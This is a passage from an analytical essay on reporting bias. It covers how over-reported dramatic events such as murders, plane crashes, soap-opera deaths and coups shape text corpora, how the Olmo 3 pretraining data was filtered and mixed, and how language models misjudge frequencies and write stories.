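The method of counting can reverse which event appears more common. Gordon and Van Durme also ran Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims such as "a person may hug a person", on books, newspapers, Wikipedia and blogs. It produced 41,215 claims about breathing and 16,890 about murder, partly because it discarded any statement about murder that didn't name a victim. Filtering text before counting it can therefore create or hide a distortion.

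Writers over-report happy events too. An Academy Award category usually has five nominees and one winner, so nominations are about five times as frequent as wins. On the web, "won the academy award" was 3.3 times as common as "nominated for the academy award". Relative to how often each happens, people mentioned wins about 17 times as often as nominations. This ratio is smaller than the one for homicide but still large.

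### Crashes

Gordon and Van Durme also compared web mentions of crashes with the number of crashes in the United States in 2006. They counted the phrases "car crash" and "car accident", and the equivalents for motorcycles and planes. The last two columns below follow from their figures, with the three kinds of crash combined into one class of events.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash | Representation ratio |
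|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 | 12,300 |

A plane crash received about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash, and a motorcycle crash received between six and seven times as many as a car crash.

The numbers of mentions per crash are informative only as a comparison between vehicles. The crashes happened in one country in one year, while the web pages came from many countries and described many years, as well as films and novels, so the figure of 0.4 mentions per car crash doesn't show that most car crashes went unmentioned. A collection of web pages twice as large would have roughly doubled every number in the fourth column, but dividing one vehicle's figure by another's removes the effect of the collection's size.

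Even the comparison is imprecise, because the mismatch differs somewhat between vehicles. People still write about plane crashes from decades ago and on other continents, but they rarely do this for car crashes. Some of the 603,933 mentions therefore refer to crashes outside the 83, which makes the ratio for planes too high.

The count of 83 is also a problem because it seems to leave out most private flying, even though it includes any event that damaged the plane. Small aircraft in the United States had well over a thousand accidents a year at the time. Adding 1,500 of them would lower the figure for planes by about 95%, to about 380 mentions per crash, which would still be more than 900 times the figure for cars.

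### Soap operas

Fiction has no accident statistics, but death rates can be calculated for long-running soap operas because they have a stable cast, their characters age roughly in real time, and fans keep careful records of who died and how. Crayford, Hooper and Evans (1997) used such records for *Death rates of characters in soap operas on British television*, a light-hearted but properly calculated study in the *British Medical Journal*. They followed the characters of *EastEnders* and *Coronation Street* from 1985 to 1997 as if they were patients.

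The main measure was the standardised mortality ratio, which is the number of deaths divided by the number expected among real people of the same ages, multiplied by 100, so 100 is normal. The ratio was 353 for *Coronation Street* and 771 for *EastEnders*, which was higher than for Formula One racing. In *EastEnders*, 17 characters died when normal death rates would have produced about two. The *EastEnders* ratio is uncertain because there were so few deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 415 to 1,127.

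After taking age and sex into account, Crayford and colleagues found that external causes of death were 2.7 times as common in four soap operas as they should have been. Without that adjustment, the difference is twentyfold: 64% of deaths in the soap operas had external causes, such as murders, car accidents and a plane crash, compared with 3.2% of deaths in the United Kingdom. The unadjusted comparison overstates the distortion because most of the characters died young, at ages when accidents and violence cause many real deaths too, while most real people die old.

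These figures are much smaller than those for terrorism or plane crashes, partly because they measure how many characters died rather than how much of the script was about death. A soap opera can spend months on one murder, while most of the characters' housework happens off screen. The share of dialogue about violent death is probably much more distorted than the death rate.

Other serials exaggerate different things. In *The Archers*, a BBC radio serial about a farming village, characters died slightly less often than the British population as a whole but had a far higher risk of a traumatic death, according to Medical Xpress' *It could be dangerous living in Ambridge* (2011). A listener would get a roughly accurate idea of the overall death rate but overestimate the risk of a traumatic death.

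Fictional crises can also end better than real ones. In *Epidemiology and prognosis of coma in daytime television dramas*, Casarett, Fishman and colleagues found 64 characters in nine American soap operas who had been unconscious for at least a day. Of these, 57 (89%) recovered fully, five died and two remained in a vegetative state. Real patients do much worse, so a viewer would learn to expect a recovery that doctors rarely see. At least for comas on daytime television, this contradicts the worrying argument's assumption that dramatic versions of a crisis end badly.

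### Disputes that reach trial

In law, one stage of the selection can be measured exactly. In the year to September 2025, American federal trial courts finished 407,379 civil cases, of which 1,681 (0.4%) reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. Another 60,674 ended without any court action.

In 1990 the share was 4.3%. The percentage somewhat overstates the recent part of the decline, because finished cases jumped from 293,539 in 2023 to 396,486 in 2024, according to U.S. Courts figures, while trials fell only from 2,093 to 1,815. But the number of trials has also dropped over the longer period, from 9,263 in 1990 to 1,681 in 2025.

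This measures how strongly the system selects cases. To calculate a representation ratio, we would also need the share of legal writing that is about trials. If everything people wrote about those 407,379 cases had been about the ones that reached trial, the ratio would be 242. The real ratio must be lower, because judges also write opinions on earlier questions, such as whether to dismiss a claim.

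A trial doesn't guarantee a useful account either. Juries sat in 1,182 of the 1,681 trials, and juries don't explain their verdicts. A judge was responsible for deciding what had happened in the other 499, or about one for every 800 finished cases. All these figures also leave out partners who settled their quarrel without suing.

### Moral events in ordinary hours

Temptation and loyalty are very different from deaths and lawsuits. The best evidence on how often they come up in people's lives is from experience sampling, in which researchers contact people at random moments and ask what has just happened to them. *Morality in everyday life* (Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues, 2014) used this method with 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada. For three days, participants' phones signalled them five times a day between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., and each time they reported whether they had done,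 received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour.

Participants sent in 13,240 reports, and 28.9% included such an act. Good acts (15.3%) were slightly more frequent than bad ones (13.6%). Half of the events concerned care or harm, and another 12.8% concerned honesty or dishonesty. Loyalty and disloyalty together made up 4.8% of the events, which is about 1.4% of all reports, or roughly one hour in 72. With twelve such hours in a day, an event of this kind would come up about every six days. Moral situations are therefore common, and even questions of loyalty are not especially rare.

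But very few of these can have been pivotal situations, and the study could not have measured how often those occur. A year contains 4,380 hours between nine in the morning and nine at night, so an event that happened to every participant once a year in those hours would appear, on average, in only about three of the 13,240 reports. An event that happens to one person in a thousand over a lifetime would almost certainly not appear.

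The study contains one direct measurement of reporting bias. Participants were more likely to report doing or receiving good acts than bad ones, but among the acts they heard about, through gossip or other channels, bad ones were more than twice as common as good ones. People may flatter themselves about their own behaviour, but they have less reason to flatter others when describing how others treated them. Both halves of the comparison come from the same people over the same three days, which no study of newspapers can match. For everyday wrongdoing, what people hear differs from what they experience by a small factor, compared with a factor of thousands for plane crashes.

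### What the ratios leave out

The large ratios in these studies all come from counting words or articles, which can mention an event without describing anyone's decisions. An article that contains "murder" several times may report only that a court has set a trial date. It would still count fully towards the 43-fold over-reporting of homicide, though it wouldn't tell readers what the killer was thinking the day before or who might have stopped him. Many web pages that contain "plane crash" are presumably about insurance, films or fear of flying, and even a full account of a crash may describe a broken part rather than a choice. Nobody seems to have measured the ratio for accounts that follow someone through a pivotal decision. It could be much lower than the ratio for mentions, or higher if writers dwell on such decisions whenever they can reconstruct them.

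The ratios also don't measure how many separate events the writing covers. A newspaper could reach a ratio of 18,000 by covering hundreds of attacks in some detail or by covering a single attack thousands of times. The 16 American terrorism deaths of 2023 came from seven incidents. If all 2,813 of the *New York Times* articles about terrorism had concerned those seven, each incident would have had an average of about 400 articles. Ritchie and Roser (2019) point out in *Why do some terrorist attacks receive more media attention than others?* that the attacks with the most deaths receive the most coverage.

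## How many different crises reach the training data

A training corpus can contain thousands of articles about only a few events. The number of different crises it covers also depends on the model's developers, who throw away most of the text they collect.

Commercial developers seldom publish details of how they build their training data. One of the fullest public accounts is *Olmo 3* (2025), in which Ai2, an American non-profit institute, documents how it built the 5.93-trillion-token pretraining corpus for an open model. Three texts about the same failed coup can illustrate the process: a news agency's report, a novel based on the events, and the court judgment that sent the plotters to prison.

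### Crawling and basic cleaning

Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly copies large parts of the public web. Ai2 started with 104 of its snapshots, taken between 2013 and 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. The news report gets in if a newspaper put it online for free, and the judgment if a court or legal website did the same. A novel still on sale will mostly be missing, apart from reviews and excerpts. Ai2's other sources are academic PDFs, code, scientific papers, mathematical web pages, and Wikipedia with its sister site Wikibooks. None is a collection of novels or court rulings, though other developers may use such collections.

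Simple rules then discard pages that are very short or very long, repeat themselves, contain too many symbols or are not in English. About 15% of the documents survive. The rules don't measure how dramatic a page is, but they still affect the three texts differently. The English news report is the most likely to survive, while a whole novel on a single page may be too long, and a coup that only Portuguese or Amharic newspapers covered disappears from the data.

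### Removing duplicates

Ai2 next removed exact copies, which cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and then near-copies, which cut it to 9.8 billion. To find near-copies, software breaks each document into short overlapping runs of tokens, then divides the number of runs two documents share by the number of distinct runs across both. Two documents that score about 0.8 or more count as duplicates. Two articles with 1,000 runs each, 900 of them shared, score 900/1,100, or 0.82, so only the more recently crawled one stays. If they share 850, they score 0.74 and both stay.

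Galtung and Ruge found that newspapers take much of their foreign news from a few agencies. If 300 websites print an agency's report on a coup unchanged, deduplication keeps one copy, but it also keeps a version that an editor has thoroughly rewritten. A last step looks for passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly 80 words, that recur in otherwise different documents, and deletes the repeats while keeping at least one occurrence. If dozens of bloggers had quoted the same paragraph of that length from a court judgment, this step would remove repeated copies of it from their posts.

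Removing duplicates probably reduces the share of dramatic material in the corpus, because people copy and quote it more than they copy descriptions of ordinary days. But most of what is removed is repetition, so the number of different coups in the corpus hardly changes. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), which describes another pretraining corpus, mentions the objection that removing duplicates across a whole collection can discard a lot of good text. The corpus's developers still did this for large web collections, reasoning that they had plenty of other text.

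### Filters for quality and toxicity

Developers also score pages for quality, and the scores depend on how they define it. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and format and measured how two common quality filters changed the mix. The FineWeb-Edu filter scores pages by educational value, and the DCLM filter by how closely they resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

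| Share of tokens | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Format** | | | |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Essays, memoirs and other nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| **Topic** | | | |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| History and geography | about 2.3% | 9.0% | 3.2% |
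| Crime and law | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |

News articles lose weight under both filters, while politics and history gain. The coup may therefore stay in the corpus, but more of the text about it will be later accounts, written by people who knew how it ended, and less will be reports from the day, when nobody knew. The novel loses weight under one filter and gains it under the other.

The judgment is harder to trace because this scheme has no separate format for court rulings. Its "legal notices" are documents like terms of service and privacy policies. By topic, the plotters' trial belongs under crime and law, but a ruling about a business partner who stole would go under finance, which includes financial crime and litigation as well as credit card advice.

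Ai2's quality filter resembles DCLM's, but it ranks pages only against others on the same topic. Ai2 discards the lowest 40% within each topic and repeats the best pages up to seven times. The filter can therefore change which pages about politics a model is trained on, but not the amount of political text. About a third of the cleaned web pages reached the final mix.

A filter for toxic text is a bigger threat to dramatic material. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, ran classifiers on more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots. One category, "sensitive subjects", was mostly news articles on topics such as war and protests. It had the third-highest share of high-quality pages, but the toxicity classifier also flagged it often. A strict filter would therefore delete well-written reports of the coup because the coup was violent.

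Deleting such text can make a model less capable. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that toxicity filtering made a model less likely to produce toxic text, but also worse at recognising it and at answering most kinds of questions. Ai2 mostly avoids this problem. It blocks spam and adult websites by address, which removes about 1% of the pool, and its list of web page filters includes no toxicity classifier.

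### Mixing in code, mathematics and synthetic text

The developers then decide how much of each topic and source to use. *Olmix* (2026) describes the method behind Ai2's mix. The developers train many tiny models on different mixtures, test them on a set of tasks, and fit a formula that predicts the error on each task from the mixture. They then look for the mixture p that minimises

(1/n) · Σ fᵢ(p) + λ · KL(p ‖ p₀), subject to pⱼ ≤ k · Nⱼ / R

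Here fᵢ(p) is the predicted error on task i, and n is the number of tasks. KL measures how far p departs from p₀, the mixture that results from using everything once, and λ sets the penalty for that departure. The condition limits repetition. In it, Nⱼ is the number of tokens available on topic j, R is the length of the training run in tokens, and k is the maximum number of repeats. If a topic has 200 billion tokens, the run has 6 trillion, and k is 4, the topic can make up at most 13% of the mix.

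The tasks are mostly mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge, so pages about coups gain weight only if they help a model on these tasks. In Ai2's corpus, the mixing raised mathematical web pages from 34 to 152 billion tokens and code from 137 to 409 billion. General web pages fell from 87% of the available text to 76% of the mix. Wikipedia and Wikibooks fell from 3.7 to 2.5 billion tokens, which is 0.04% of the mix. Yet Wikipedia may be the only detailed English source on many obscure coups.

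When Wettig and colleagues chose a data mixture to suit two popular tests, one of general knowledge and one of common sense, history rose from about 2.3% to 4.1% and politics from 7.9% to 9.1%. News articles fell from 9.0% to 3.1%, and creative writing, which includes novels, fell proportionally further, from 1.9% to 0.3%.

After pretraining, Ai2 continues training on another 100 billion tokens in a stage called midtraining. About 58% of this text is synthetic, mostly mathematics, code, questions with answers, and worked reasoning. For one part, a model rewrote discussions from academic sections of Reddit as multiple-choice questions. An argument about why a coup failed could become a question with one right answer. Synthetic text could add accounts of crises that someone calmed down early, but in *Olmo 3* it mainly reduces the dramatic material's share of the text.

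### An estimate for coups

Nobody seems to have published a count of how much text in a training corpus is about coups. A rough estimate is possible, but two of its inputs are guesses and a third is a rule of thumb.

1. The corpus has 10 trillion tokens, and 76% of them come from general web pages, as in Ai2's mix. That makes 7.6 trillion.
2. Politics and history make up 10.2% of the web text, as in the corpus of Wettig and colleagues before filtering. That makes about 780 billion tokens.
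3. One in a thousand of those tokens is on a page mainly about a coup or an attempted coup. This is a guess, and it gives 780 million tokens.
4. Each different page supplies about 1,430 tokens, counting repeats, which is the average for web pages in Ai2's mix. That makes about 540,000 pages.
5. The pages cover 1,000 different coups and attempts, from antiquity to the present. This is also a guess.
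6. Coverage falls steeply from the most famous coup downwards, so that the second gets half as many pages as the first, the third gets a third as many, and so on.

The third assumption has the largest effect on the estimated amount of text. The total would be about 80 million tokens if the true share were one in 10,000, and about 8 billion if it were one in 100. The estimate leaves out academic PDFs, Wikipedia and stories that the classifier put under other topics.

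The middle figure is only about 0.008% of the corpus, but reading that much text would take about 13 years at eight hours a day. That share is well within the range of frequencies at which Huang and colleagues planted their artificial puzzles, although only their larger models learned the rare puzzles.

The estimated pages divide very unequally between the coups.

| Coups, from most to least covered | Share of pages | Pages per coup |
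|---|---|---|
| 1st | 13% | 72,000 |
| 2nd to 10th | 26% | 15,500 |
| 11th to 100th | 30% | 1,800 |
| 101st to 1,000th | 31% | 185 |

If qᵢ is the share of coup pages about coup i, two coup pages chosen at random are about the same coup with probability Σ qᵢ². Here that is about 1 in 34, the same as if the corpus covered only 34 coups, all equally. The figure of 34 depends heavily on the sixth assumption, and perfectly equal coverage would raise it to 1,000. Doubling the size of the crawl would change it very little, because it would add many pages about famous coups but few coups that weren't already mentioned.

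### Why different cases matter more than repeated ones

Ten thousand articles about one failed coup provide only one observation for estimating how often coups succeed. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of independent cases. If about half of coups succeed, 1,000 equally weighted cases would give an error of 1.6 percentage points. With the unequal weights in the table, the effective n is 34 and the error is 8.6 points. Treating all 540,000 pages as separate cases would wrongly give an error of less than 0.1 points.

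Pretraining comes close to this mistake, because its loss counts tokens rather than events. The most famous coup in the estimate has about 1,000 times the weight of the least famous one. A model can also predict how a famous coup ended by recognising the names, without learning what made it fail. To learn that, it needs examples that differ in ways that might matter, such as whether the president was abroad or whether the air force joined in.

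Experiments also suggest that repeated text is less useful than new text, though the effect can be small. In one comparison in *Data, Data Everywhere*, models trained on each source at most once averaged 67.1 on standard tests, against 66.6 for models trained on a source up to four times. *Olmo 3* also cites earlier work in which the benefit of repeating documents faded quickly after a handful of passes. But Ai2 got better results by repeating the best pages a few times than by using every page equally often in a larger or smaller selection, so some repetition is useful when good text is scarce.

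Different accounts of a crisis are also more useful than copies of one account. If the president, a plotter and a soldier at the palace gate each describe the same night, a reader learns how it looked to people who knew different things. Fifty such accounts of one night could teach more about judgment than fifty brief entries in a list of coups. But they wouldn't show what would have happened if the soldier had opened the gate.

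### Famous cases with a changed detail

If a model has mostly learned one famous version of a situation, it may give the famous answer even when the facts are different. Researchers test this by changing a detail in a well-known riddle. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 pairs of original and altered riddles. In one original riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, spends three days in town and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so there is no puzzle to solve.

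Nine models answered each version ten times. They got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, and about nine in ten of their errors on the altered ones came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. One hundred people got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. This makes the wording less likely to explain the models' errors, since the people also had to answer "How is this possible?" about the cowboy who left on Monday.

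Fascendini and colleagues tested how well models had memorised real riddles by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve an altered version. So extra copies of a famous case in the training data can make a model worse at handling a similar case with different facts.

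*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar result. The best of the 11 models it tested solved nearly all of a set of familiar logic puzzles, but scores dropped sharply when the details changed. Prompting models to reason in a structured way narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Medical ethics is closer to a pivotal situation. In the surgeon riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues changed the riddle to state outright that the father was the surgeon, and some models still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother.

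The researchers also changed a standard case in which parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. In the new version the parents had agreed to the transfusion, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* (2025) reports that the models only sometimes missed a change, but usually gave the answer to the famous version when they did. The models included OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, so reasoning doesn't always prevent the error.

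Trolley problems are harder to use for such a test. In the original, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it towards one person instead. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) gave models many variants, including ones in which pulling the lever would destroy the *Mona Lisa* or kill the bystander's mother. Most of these have no agreed answer. If a model pulls the lever, its choice alone doesn't show whether it considered the painting or repeated what it has read about the original. A version in which the five people are already dead would be a clearer test.

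The riddle study is the most recent of these tests, and its nine models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops between real and altered riddles, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest and usually detected that the trick was gone. None of the models used extended reasoning, which people often turn on for difficult questions. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of newer models. Gemini's result suggests that the problem is shrinking, but it was still common among leading models in 2026.

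This is a reason to doubt the fourth step of the hopeful argument, from reading to acting. A model trained on thousands of retellings of Stanislav Petrov's false alarm has learned that a warning of incoming missiles can be wrong. But if it later has to assess a warning that several independent radars confirm, it would be dangerous to conclude, as Petrov did, that the alarm is false.

### What is still thin

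The web has plenty of first-person writing (personal blogs made up 22.9% of the corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted), but few bloggers have had to decide whether to join a coup. People who have are more likely to write memoirs, which are usually published as books and so reach an open corpus like Ai2's mainly as excerpts. Memoirists also know how things turned out and have reputations to protect. If 1% of the estimated pages about coups describe what someone was considering before they decided, there are about 5,400 such pages, and nearly 40% of them concern the ten most famous coups.

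Records from before the outcome are rarer still, and privacy rules remove some of them. Ai2 discards PDFs that link personal details to an individual, unless they are a type of document meant for the public. This is a sensible protection, but it could also remove a private letter in which an officer explains why he is about to refuse an order. Transcripts of interviews and court hearings may be the best substitute, since the people in them must answer questions about what they knew at the time. All transcripts, including those of films and podcasts, made up 2.5% of the sorted web corpus.

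Training data contains even less about situations that only an AI system could be in, such as learning that its developer plans to retrain it tonight or receiving instructions from a copy of itself. The text that does exist is mostly fiction, forum debate and research on AI safety, and much of it repeats a few well-known plots. Real cases have begun to accumulate only since companies started giving AI agents real work, and Ai2's web pages stop at the end of 2024. Some developers may also deliberately remove text about AI, as Tice and colleagues did in an experiment.

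About 14% of Ai2's midtraining data consists of instructions with replies and of worked reasoning, so it does include text in an assistant's voice. But the reasoning is largely about mathematics and code. An assistant that finds signs of fraud in a company's accounts therefore has to draw on stories about human whistleblowers, who could usually wait a week, phone a lawyer or ask a colleague whether they had misread the figures.

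## What models come to expect from over-reported events

When an assistant finds a page missing from a company's accounts, its response should depend on how often business partners steal from each other and what a missing page usually leads to. Over-reporting can distort a model's estimates of both, but one can be accurate while the other is wrong. For example, a model may give the correct rate of theft when someone asks for it and still treat every missing page as the start of a crime.

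### Early models and the frequency of murder

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020), Shwartz and Choi tested whether models had absorbed the bias that Gordon and Van Durme found in word counts. They listed things that people do or undergo, from blinking and breathing to being murdered, and used American statistics to estimate how often each happens in a lifetime. They had BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 complete sentences such as "The person is ...", and compared the models' scores with these estimates.

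They made the comparison with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in Ai2's formula for mixing data. It compares two lists of shares, here each action's share of everything people do and its share of the model's scores. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares for each action, then averages these logarithms using one of the lists as weights. The result is zero if the lists are identical and grows as they differ more. In the invented town, where theft makes up 0.1% of disputes and 30% of the writing, the divergence is about 1.5 with the writing as weights and 0.35 with the disputes as weights. Because the result depends on the choice of weights, a single figure means little on its own, but figures from the same study can be compared.

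Word counts from the web diverged from real-life frequencies by 2.94, compared with 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2, so all three models were a worse guide to what people do than the counts. The models did better than the counts on some frequent actions, such as blinking and eating, but worse on thinking and breathing, and they exaggerated rare events. BERT's most probable completion of "The person is" was "killed", just ahead of "married". BERT overestimated how often people die, perhaps because it was trained on Wikipedia, which has many biographies of dead people. RoBERTa was trained on more web text and overestimated how often people are murdered or arrested.

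Some exaggeration is unsurprising, because pretraining teaches a model to match what people write rather than what they do. More surprisingly, the models exaggerated some rare events even more than the word counts did. Shwartz and Choi concluded that models amplify the bias in their training text, but their counts came from a different collection of text than the one the models were trained on, which may explain some of the gap.

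### What happens after someone turns on a tap

Shwartz and Choi also had models continue a scene that began "The man turned on the faucet. As a result,". The original GPT wrote that "the water started running in a steady stream". The largest version of GPT-2 wrote in one continuation that water gushed out of the sink, and in another that "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere". A smaller version of GPT-2 wrote that a fire started. In another scene, a man received a parking ticket. He paid it in GPT's continuation, but was arrested in the continuations from both versions of GPT-2.

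The blood may have appeared by chance, because that continuation came from a method that picks each next word at random from the ten most likely. The arrests are harder to attribute to chance, because they came from beam search, which looks for a continuation that is highly probable as a whole.

Gordon and Van Durme's account of reporting bias would predict this kind of mistake, since people rarely write about a tap that works. But a few examples can't show how often models made it. In a multiple-choice test on causes and effects, the best of these models chose the more plausible option 61% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 55%. The models were bad at judging consequences in general, including undramatic ones.

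### What larger models learned

The models in that study were tiny by current standards, and model size affects the results. The colour study by Liu and colleagues included 198 objects, such as carrots, that have one typical colour. Choosing the colour that appeared most often beside the object's name in Google's book data gave the right answer for 44% of them, and small models did no better. The largest version of GPT-3 reached 82% after seeing five worked examples, and Google's PaLM reached 81%. Larger versions of PaLM gave answers closer to human judgments and slightly further from the word counts.

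Liu and colleagues mention a possible reason. Their question began "It is known that most", and a large model may have learned that writers don't mention unusual colours after the word "most". People who write about green bananas don't say that most bananas are green. The worked examples also helped a great deal, since PaLM got only 53% right without them. So the models had learned more about colours than their answers showed when the question gave fewer cues about the kind of answer expected.

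Events are harder for models than colours. *Event knowledge in large language models* tested whether five base models gave the more plausible sentence in a pair a higher probability. When one sentence was possible and the other mostly impossible ("The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher"), the models did so in 93% to 98% of pairs. When both were possible but one was less likely ("The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny"), the models were right in 74% to 84% of pairs, and people in 95%. Larger models did better on these pairs, but even the largest, with 30 billion parameters, scored well below people.

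Reporting bias offers an explanation for the gap. Writers almost never describe laptops that buy teachers, so the absence of such sentences is informative. They do write about unlikely events, and a boy who tutors his nanny would make a better story than the reverse. This explanation is incomplete because the pairs also differed in other ways, such as that the impossible sentences usually had an object doing something only a person can do, which is easy to spot. But the study found that this difference and the choice of words could not fully explain the gap.

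Pivotal situations such as coups and embezzlement are possible but rare, like the cases of the nanny and the boy. A model can learn to rule out impossible events without learning how rare these are.

### Frequency and risk estimates by recent models

Since these studies, models have become assistants that can give useful but rough answers to direct questions about rates. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for 178 statistics that nobody was likely to have published, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The estimates were about as accurate as those from a random sample of five cases, and the models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

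Newer and larger models make smaller errors. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) put 400 similar questions to eleven models. Claude Opus 4.5 was typically off by about 23%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by about 90%. Telling models to reason for longer did not consistently improve their answers. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, but these did so only 9% to 44% of the time.

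On questions from an American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. One would expect such low estimates from models trained on writing that leaves out ordinary ailments, though Hobor and colleagues suggest that models simply default to low numbers when uncertain about health. The models had trouble with common conditions. For conditions that affected fewer than one person in five, they nearly always beat a blind guess of 50%, but that guess is easy to beat when a condition is rare.

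Models' answers to forecasting questions lean more towards drama. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three models 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about whether some event would happen. The average probability they gave was too high by 7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models also tended to be wrong about the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, so asking a second model would have been a poor check on the first. Shared training data is one possible cause. These models are old, though, and other habits, such as a preference for answering yes, could also make forecasts too high.

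A test on newer models supports the simpler explanation. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) described 60 everyday situations to 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They asked each model for the chance of a good outcome, such as a student passing an exam, and separately for the chance that it would not happen. The two answers should add up to 100%, but the average total was 4 to 17 points too high in 14 models and too low in the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (by 5 points) and Sonnet 4.6 (by 8).

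Cho and Koshiyama call the first pattern optimism and the second pessimism. But their score is the sum of the two answers minus 100, so a model scores +20 whether it gives success 80% and failure 40% or the reverse. The totals do show that most of these models overstate, on average, the chance of whatever outcome the question names. This fits Spiro's result and doesn't require a bias toward predicting disaster. The overstatement still matters in a crisis, because someone worried about theft will usually ask how likely theft is.

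When models rate risks directly, their ratings are sometimes lower than people's and sometimes higher. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) had five models rate 18 cybersecurity scenarios, and their ratings were consistently lower than those of senior experts. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models expressed far more concern than people about moral and health risks. But the same models often showed less concern than people about taking those risks, so a model's stated level of alarm poorly predicts how carefully it will behave.

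The simple picture from 2020, in which models greatly overestimate how common murder is, therefore no longer describes how they answer direct questions. Their errors now depend on the subject, the wording and the company that trained them. All of these tests used models from early 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since. None of the tests covered betrayals, coups or other pivotal events, for which there is often no true rate to check an answer against.

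### Why correct statistics and dramatic stories can coexist

A language model can state the murder rate correctly and then fill a story with murders without contradicting itself. To predict text well, it has to reproduce both the low murder rates in statistical reports and the frequent murders in thrillers. Training never requires the murder rate in its thrillers to match the one in its reports.

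When a model continues a scene, the chance of a given ending depends on what kind of text the scene seems to come from:

P(ending | scene) = Σ P(kind of text | scene) × P(ending | scene, kind of text)

Suppose a text begins with a bookkeeper who notices a missing page. Say that 70% of texts with this beginning are stories, and that 60% of those turn out to be about theft. The other 30% are advice for small businesses, and 2% of those are about theft. The model should then expect theft with a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 43%. If someone asks the same model what share of partners' disputes involve theft, the question resembles a statistical report, and the model may correctly answer 0.1%. (Whether a model takes a scene for fiction at all is a separate matter.)

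In the control condition of *OptimismBench*, the description stated a rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, and every model repeated it exactly. The errors appeared only when models had to work out a probability themselves. In those cases, adding one sentence to the description, such as that a company's founder had ten years of experience in the industry, moved the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 7 to 15 points. Some movement is reasonable, since experience is evidence about a company's chances, but without a true probability to compare with, nobody can tell how much of the shift was justified.

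### Post-training makes stories milder

Assistants' stories, however, are usually gentler than people's. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024), Tian, Huang and colleagues compared film synopses from Wikipedia with ones GPT-4 wrote from the same titles, settings and genres. The hero's fortunes steadily declined in 14.6% of the human synopses but only 1.3% of GPT-4's. Plots with a fall, a recovery and a final fall made up 9.3% of the human synopses and 1.7% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 also introduced the major setback and the climax too early, which left less room for suspense. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) similarly reported that GPT-3.5's stories were more positive and less varied than those people wrote from the same prompts.

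Tian and colleagues suspected that training on human feedback was responsible, but they had no base model for comparison. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison using an open 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The model continued 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, each cut off partway through, first as a base model and then after each stage of post-training. A classifier labelled the main emotion of each sentence.

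| Share of sentences | Human authors | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human writers whose stories it was continuing. This comparison is the closest modern equivalent of the faucet test, and it suggests that greater size alone has not stopped base models from overproducing drama. Li and colleagues think the cause is probably the large amount of emotional writing on the web, though they didn't test this. After post-training, the model wrote less than half as much conflict as the human writers did.

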